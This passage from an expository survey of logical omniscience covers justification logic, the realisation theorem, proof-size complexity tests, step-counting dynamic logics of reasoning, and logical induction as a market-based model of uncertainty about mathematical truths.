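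If x is a reason for p→q and y is a reason for p, then the sum x+y is a reason for both, but the axioms do not make it a reason for q. So x+y fits someone who has both sources, even if they have not combined them as x·y does.

### Constants in place of necessitation

Justification logic has no rule that leads from φ to t:φ for an arbitrary theorem φ. It has a list, the *constant specification*, that assigns constants to axioms. If the list assigns c to an axiom, we may write down c: followed by that axiom. This is enough to prove the counterpart of K(p∧q)→Kp:

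1. c:((p∧q)→p) (from the list)
2. c:((p∧q)→p) → (x:(p∧q) → (c·x):p) (application)
3. x:(p∧q) → (c·x):p (1, 2, MP)

Given a reason x for the conjunction, the reason for p is x together with one logical axiom. The counterpart of agglomeration needs a constant d for p→(q→(p∧q)), and two uses of application give

(x:p ∧ y:q) → ((d·x)·y):(p∧q).

This term contains two variables, because the agent has combined two things it learned. The term c·x contains only one.

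A theorem that is not an axiom has no constant, but we can build a term for it from its proof, line by line. Each axiom gets its constant. If ψ came by modus ponens from χ→ψ and χ, whose terms are s and t, then ψ gets the term s·t. A line that came from the list, such as c:((p∧q)→p), gets the term !c. So if φ is a theorem, then t:φ is also a theorem for some term t without variables. This result is called *internalisation*. Necessitation is now a fact we prove about the system, and t shows how we proved φ.

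Internalisation requires every axiom to have a constant. If no axiom has one, application still holds but no formula t:φ is a theorem, so the agent obeys distribution without necessitation. If only some axioms have constants, the agent accepts only those axioms. The logic of Bucheli and colleagues also contains operators for time, which have their own necessitation rules, and they had to extend their first system before it had internalisation.

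The models add an *evidence function* to the usual accessible worlds. In *Complexity Jumps In Multiagent Justification Logic Under Interacting Justifications* (Achilleos 2014), t:φ is true at a world w if the function assigns t to φ as evidence at w and φ is true at every world accessible from w. This resembles the clause for awareness, except that if the function assigns s to φ→ψ and t to φ, it must also assign s·t to ψ. This requirement makes the application axiom valid. The function need not assign the same reasons to equivalent formulas. For example, a reason x for p→q may not be a reason for ¬q→¬p, although e·x is one if e is a reason for (p→q)→(¬q→¬p).

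The Logic of Proofs also includes the truth axiom, t:φ→φ. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove "if some proof of φ exists, then φ" unless it proves φ. But for any *particular* t, it can prove "if t is a proof of φ, then φ". If t is a proof of φ, then arithmetic proves φ. If it is not, this can be checked in arithmetic, which then proves that the antecedent is false.

### The realisation theorem

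If we replace every term in a theorem of justification logic with K, we always get a theorem of the corresponding modal logic. This is because application becomes the distribution axiom, sum becomes the tautology Kφ→Kφ, and the formulas from the list become cases of necessitation.

Artemov's *realisation theorem* covers the harder direction, from modal logic to justification logic. He proved it for S4 and the Logic of Proofs, and it also holds for system K and the basic logic of application and sum. **If φ is a theorem of the modal logic, we can replace each K in φ with a term so that the result is a theorem of the justification logic.** Each K in the position of an assumption can become a different variable, and the other Ks become terms built from those variables and constants. In K(p∧q)→Kp, for example, the first K becomes x and the second becomes c·x. As with internalisation, every axiom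 needs a constant.

The usual proof starts from a sequent derivation without cut. The rule for K lets us infer KΓ ⇒ Kφ from Γ ⇒ φ. We give each formula in Γ its own variable and then follow the derivation of φ from Γ to build the term for φ. A cut on Kχ would cause trouble because the same K would have to become a compound term in one premise, where Kχ is a conclusion, and a variable in the other, where Kχ is an assumption.

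The theorem also shows why we need sums. The formula (Kp∨Kq)→K(p∨q) becomes

(x:p ∨ y:q) → ((c·x)+(d·y)):(p∨q),

where c is now a constant for p→(p∨q) and d a constant for q→(p∨q). Only one of x and y may be a good reason, and a single term has to cover both cases.

Whenever the two principles imply that an agent knows something, we can write out a derivation of it from the agent's other reasons. This supports reading Kφ as "there is a reason for φ". In *Necessity as justified truth*, Lewitzka (2012) builds a logic on this idea, with □φ equivalent to "some justification for φ exists". The distribution axiom then follows from application, because if s is a reason for φ→ψ and t is a reason for φ, then s·t is a reason for ψ. To restore necessitation, Lewitzka adds □φ→□□φ and a special rule for axioms.

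On this reading, however, the agent is as omniscient as before. The evidence function accepts s·t whenever it accepts s and t, so the agent has a reason for every consequence of what it knows, however long the term. Justification logic doesn't limit the agent's reasoning, but it lets us measure how much reasoning each piece of knowledge would take.

### A test based on the size of proofs

Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, compare chess with noughts and crosses. In both games, a strategy that never loses follows from the rules. Many adults can play noughts and crosses without losing, but nobody has found such a strategy for chess. Models that only allow or deny knowledge of a formula, such as those with awareness sets or impossible worlds, do not explain this difference, because it lies in how much reasoning is needed to find the strategy.

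Artemov and Kuznets therefore propose two tests for a logic of knowledge. Let A be a theorem stating that φ is known.

- A logic passes the *weak test* if φ always has a proof whose size is at most some fixed polynomial in the size of A.
- A logic passes the *strong test* if an efficient algorithm can always construct a proof of φ from A.

They measure the proof against A rather than φ because a statement that something is known may contain more information than the thing known. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem helped nobody to know that it was true. By contrast, the proof assistant Coq produced a long term for the Four Colour Theorem, from which another computer can recover the whole proof.

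In system K, A is Kφ, which is one symbol longer than φ. Necessitation makes Kφ a theorem for every theorem φ. For the system to pass the weak test, every theorem, including every tautology, would therefore need a proof whose size is polynomial in the theorem's length. We could then recognise tautologies by guessing a short proof and checking it, which would put the problem in the class NP.

Recognising tautologies is one of the hardest problems in *co-NP*, the class of problems where a "no" answer is easy to check. So if system K passed the weak test, NP and co-NP would be the same class, and no one knows whether they are. If it passed the strong test, P would equal NP. Artemov and Kuznets prove that both results also hold for the common epistemic logics, including S4 and S5.

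Making every tautology an axiom of system K would give each one a one-line proof, but it wouldn't let the system pass easily. The tests require that proofs be quick to check, and checking such a line means finding out whether the formula is a tautology. Counting the lines of a proof instead of its symbols doesn't help either. Suppose the logic has finitely many axiom schemes and a theorem has a proof with few lines, some of them enormous. It is enough to guess the proof's outline, meaning the scheme behind each axiom and the earlier lines that each rule uses. An efficient procedure then works out the most general formula that a proof with this outline can establish. The usual logics therefore fail under this measure too, unless NP equals co-NP.

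Statements of the form t:φ do better because the term t outlines the proof. Achilleos gives a procedure for checking whether t:φ is a theorem when each constant stands for whole axiom schemes. It guesses which scheme each constant contributes and which side of each sum matters, then works up through the term. This puts the problem in NP. Artemov and Kuznets prove, without relying on any unproved assumption about complexity, that if every theorem has a reason and the theorems of the form t:φ are in NP, then some equivalent proof system passes the weak test.

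The strong test requires that a proof can be found in polynomial time, without guessing. *Logical omniscience as a computational complexity problem*, an earlier paper by the same two logicians, uses this test and reports that justification logics pass it for statements of the form t:φ.

A logic that records reasons can also be easier to decide. Deciding whether a formula is a theorem of system K is complete for polynomial space. For the single-agent justification logics whose complexity was known in 2014, Achilleos reports that the same problem lies in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which most complexity theorists believe is smaller than polynomial space. This advantage can disappear when several agents can use each other's reasons, since the problem is hard for polynomial space in some logics with two agents and for exponential time in some with three.

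### Knowledge after a step of thought

A different approach leaves out the reasons and represents thinking as an action. Duc, in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, objects that weakening the logic of knowledge replaces omniscience with "logical ignorance". His alternative to the distribution axiom is

(Kφ ∧ K(φ→ψ)) → ⟨F⟩Kψ,

where ⟨F⟩ means "after some course of thought by the agent". Neither of the two principles holds for K alone in his system. Even K(φ∧ψ)→Kφ fails, and at a given moment the agent may know no logical truth at all. But both principles return with ⟨F⟩ in front, at least for formulas without knowledge operators. If φ is a tautology, ⟨F⟩Kφ is a theorem, and if φ→ψ is a tautology, so is Kφ→⟨F⟩Kψ.

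An agent who reasons in several steps has to remember its premises, so Duc assumes that an agent keeps what it knows while it reasons. He has to exclude some formulas about the agent's own ignorance from this assumption. If an agent knows that it does not know q and then deduces q, what it knew about itself is no longer true. Duc also rejects a version of negative introspection on which an agent who does not know φ can find this out by reflection, because the agent may come to know φ while reflecting.

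The case of Mary's tax return also counts against the assumption that knowledge survives thinking, because putting her evidence together cost her a premise.

Duc's operator does not measure how much reasoning an agent needs. He considers giving each rule its own action, so that an agent who knows p∧(p→q) comes to know p∧q by splitting the conjunction, applying modus ponens and joining the results. He decides against this because the choice of basic rules is arbitrary and we often care only about the outcome. Artemov and Kuznets object that without quantities, the logic again cannot distinguish chess from noughts and crosses. Duc later added operators for what an agent can know after 0, 1, 2 or more steps, but Artemov and Kuznets report that he left this system unfinished.

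Johan van Benthem's version, as Hawke and colleagues describe it, labels each step of reasoning with its conclusion instead of the rule used. Eφ means that the agent explicitly knows φ. If Eφ and E(φ→ψ) are true, then so is [#ψ]Eψ, which means that the agent explicitly knows ψ after realising that ψ.

Bjerring and Skipper write ⟨n⟩Bφ for "the agent believes φ after some n steps of reasoning", where one step is one use of a rule from a chosen set. If ψ follows from φ₁, …, φₖ in n steps and the agent believes all of these premises, then ⟨n⟩Bψ is true. If φ is provable from no premises in n steps, then ⟨n⟩Bφ is true. These are versions of the two principles that record the number of steps. The numbers can be added, so if an agent can believe p after one step and p→q after two, it can believe q after 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps, because modus ponens takes one more.

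This gives Bjerring and Skipper a way to describe an agent who is competent but not omniscient. They cannot require such an agent to believe every trivial consequence of its beliefs, because long proofs consist of trivial steps. Jago accepts that the agent must therefore miss some trivial consequence, and holds that it is never determinate which one. Bjerring and Skipper say instead that a competent agent can immediately answer "yes" when asked about a trivial consequence. The question prompts the inference, so the agent need not have believed the answer beforehand.

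Their models use impossible worlds. A step of reasoning replaces each accessible impossible world with one whose list of truths also includes something that follows by a rule. ⟨n⟩Bφ means that the agent can come to believe φ within n steps, and it is true if φ follows within n steps at every accessible world. But this condition can make the number of steps too low. Suppose two impossible worlds are accessible. Only p and p→q are true at one of them, and only r and r→q at the other. The agent believes none of these four formulas, because each is missing from one of the worlds. Yet q follows in one step at both, so ⟨1⟩Bq is true even though the agent believes no premise that supports q.

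Some steps are also harder than others. Solaki, Berto and Smets (2019), in *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking*, cite experiments in which people find modus tollens (from φ→ψ and ¬ψ to ¬φ) harder than modus ponens. In their logic, each rule uses a set amount of resources such as time and memory, and the agent has a limited capacity. In their example, Jill believes that the chance of surviving a month after an operation is 90%, and that if so, the chance of dying within a month is 10%, but she has not concluded that the chance of dying is 10%. Modus ponens takes 3 units of time and 2 of memory. She starts with 15 and 9, so one use leaves her with 12 and 7. Four uses would leave 3 and 1, which is too little memory for a fifth.

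Solaki and colleagues also let an agent rule out impossible worlds by inference. These worlds never contain an explicit contradiction, such as both p and ¬p, but they may contain an implicit one. If a reasoning step would make the contradiction explicit, the agent rules out that world.

We can compare the approaches using the example of an agent who has read in the manual that the siren sounds if the alarm is on (p→q), has seen that the alarm is on (p), and has heard from a resident that the neighbours wake if the siren sounds (q→r). Let x, y and z be the agent's reasons for these three claims, respectively.

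| How the logic represents reasoning | What it implies about r | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| reasons | (z·(x·y)):r | each inference appears in the term |
| some course of thought | ⟨F⟩Kr | nothing |
| acts of realising | [#q][#r]Er | the conclusions, but not their cost |
| numbered steps | ⟨2⟩Br | two steps |
| rules with costs | ⟨MP⟩⟨MP⟩Br | 6 units of time and 4 of memory at Jill's rates |

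Artemov and Kuznets point out that counting steps shows only what an agent *can* come to know in n steps if it chooses the right ones, and it may choose badly. If ten inferences are available at every step, there are 10²⁰ ways to take twenty steps, and only one of them may lead to the conclusion.

Factoring shows how much harder it can be to find a proof than to follow one. An eavesdropper could confirm the secret factors with one multiplication, so there is a short term t that would justify believing in them. Neither the number of steps nor the size of the term includes the work of searching for the right multiplication. Even the strong test starts from a statement that already contains t. These logics give a good description of the effort of following a proof, but much of our ignorance of mathematics comes from the difficulty of finding one.

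### Coherent probability

Someone looking for a proof may already think the theorem is likely to be true. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this attitude, because a *coherent* assignment of probabilities, one that obeys the usual laws, gives every tautology probability 1. If we also treat the truths of arithmetic as certain, the probability that a very distant digit of π is a 7 must be 0 or 1, even though nobody has computed the digit and one in ten seems reasonable.

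In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring treat coherence as the version of logical omniscience that applies to degrees of belief. They object that some attempts to avoid it introduce another logical idealisation, while others give up logical competence.

One attempt assigns probabilities to all the ways the agent *thinks* the world might be, whether or not they are logically possible. Dogramaci argues that once the agent no longer has to be certain of every logical truth, this approach places no requirements on the agent at all. Halpern and Pucella's result about impossible worlds, where a formula's probability could be any number from 0 to 1, also suggests this. Dogramaci instead proposes norms for the process of reasoning, an approach similar to the dynamic logics.

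### Logical induction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, has a more developed theory of changing probabilities. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a separate *deductive process* gradually proves theorems. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain this using a stock market. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. If the reasoner gives φ a probability of 0.5 on day n, anyone may buy shares in φ from it or sell them to it for 50 cents each that day.

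The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. This criterion ensures that the prices conform to logic in the limit, even though it is not stated in terms of tautologies or consistency.

Suppose the price of some theorem φ were below 90 cents on infinitely many days. Once the deductive process has proved φ, each share is certain to pay $1. A trader could wait for the proof and then buy one share on each of those days, gaining at least 10 cents every time at no risk. Its profits would grow without bound, which the criterion forbids. The same argument works for any threshold below $1, so the probability of every theorem tends to 1. Necessitation therefore holds for certainty, but only in the limit.

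The same kind of argument recovers distribution. Suppose a trader sells one share in p and one in p→q, and buys one in q. In each of the four alarm worlds, the trader then owes at most $1 overall. If the sales brought in $1.05 more than the share in q cost, the trader keeps at least 5 cents. So in the long run the prices must satisfy P(q) ≥ P(p) + P(p→q) − 1, as coherent probabilities always do. If P(p) and P(p→q) both tend to 1, so does P(q).

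*Logical Induction* proves that some computable procedure meets the criterion, and that every such procedure also performs well at finite times, not only in the limit. Suppose a fast program lists infinitely many theorems whose proofs get longer and longer. The probability that the reasoner gives to the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, even if the deductive process proves that theorem only much later. The reasoner has learned to trust the pattern, which Garrabrant and colleagues describe as outpacing the deductive process.

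When there is no pattern to exploit, the probabilities settle on the observed frequencies. Suppose each sentence on the list is the claim that a particular digit of π is a 7, and the digits get more and more distant, always too far out for the reasoner to compute in time. If a tenth of the sentences are true and no efficient trader can predict which, the probability the reasoner gives the nth sentence on day n approaches one in ten.

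A logical inductor also comes to trust its own future probabilities. Roughly, on the supposition that it will later give φ a probability above 0.9, it already gives φ a probability of about 0.9 or more. This property resembles the truth axiom, but with degrees of belief. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent theory containing arithmetic from trusting its own proofs in the corresponding way.

These guarantees don't specify how soon they take effect. We could change the prices on any finite number of days, and the market would still satisfy the criterion. A reasoner could therefore give p∨¬p a probability of 0.1 today, or for the next million days, and still satisfy it. The procedure in *Logical Induction* is also far too slow to use. The paper compares it with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of ideal prediction, which no computer can carry out, rather than with efficient methods for calculating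 probabilities.
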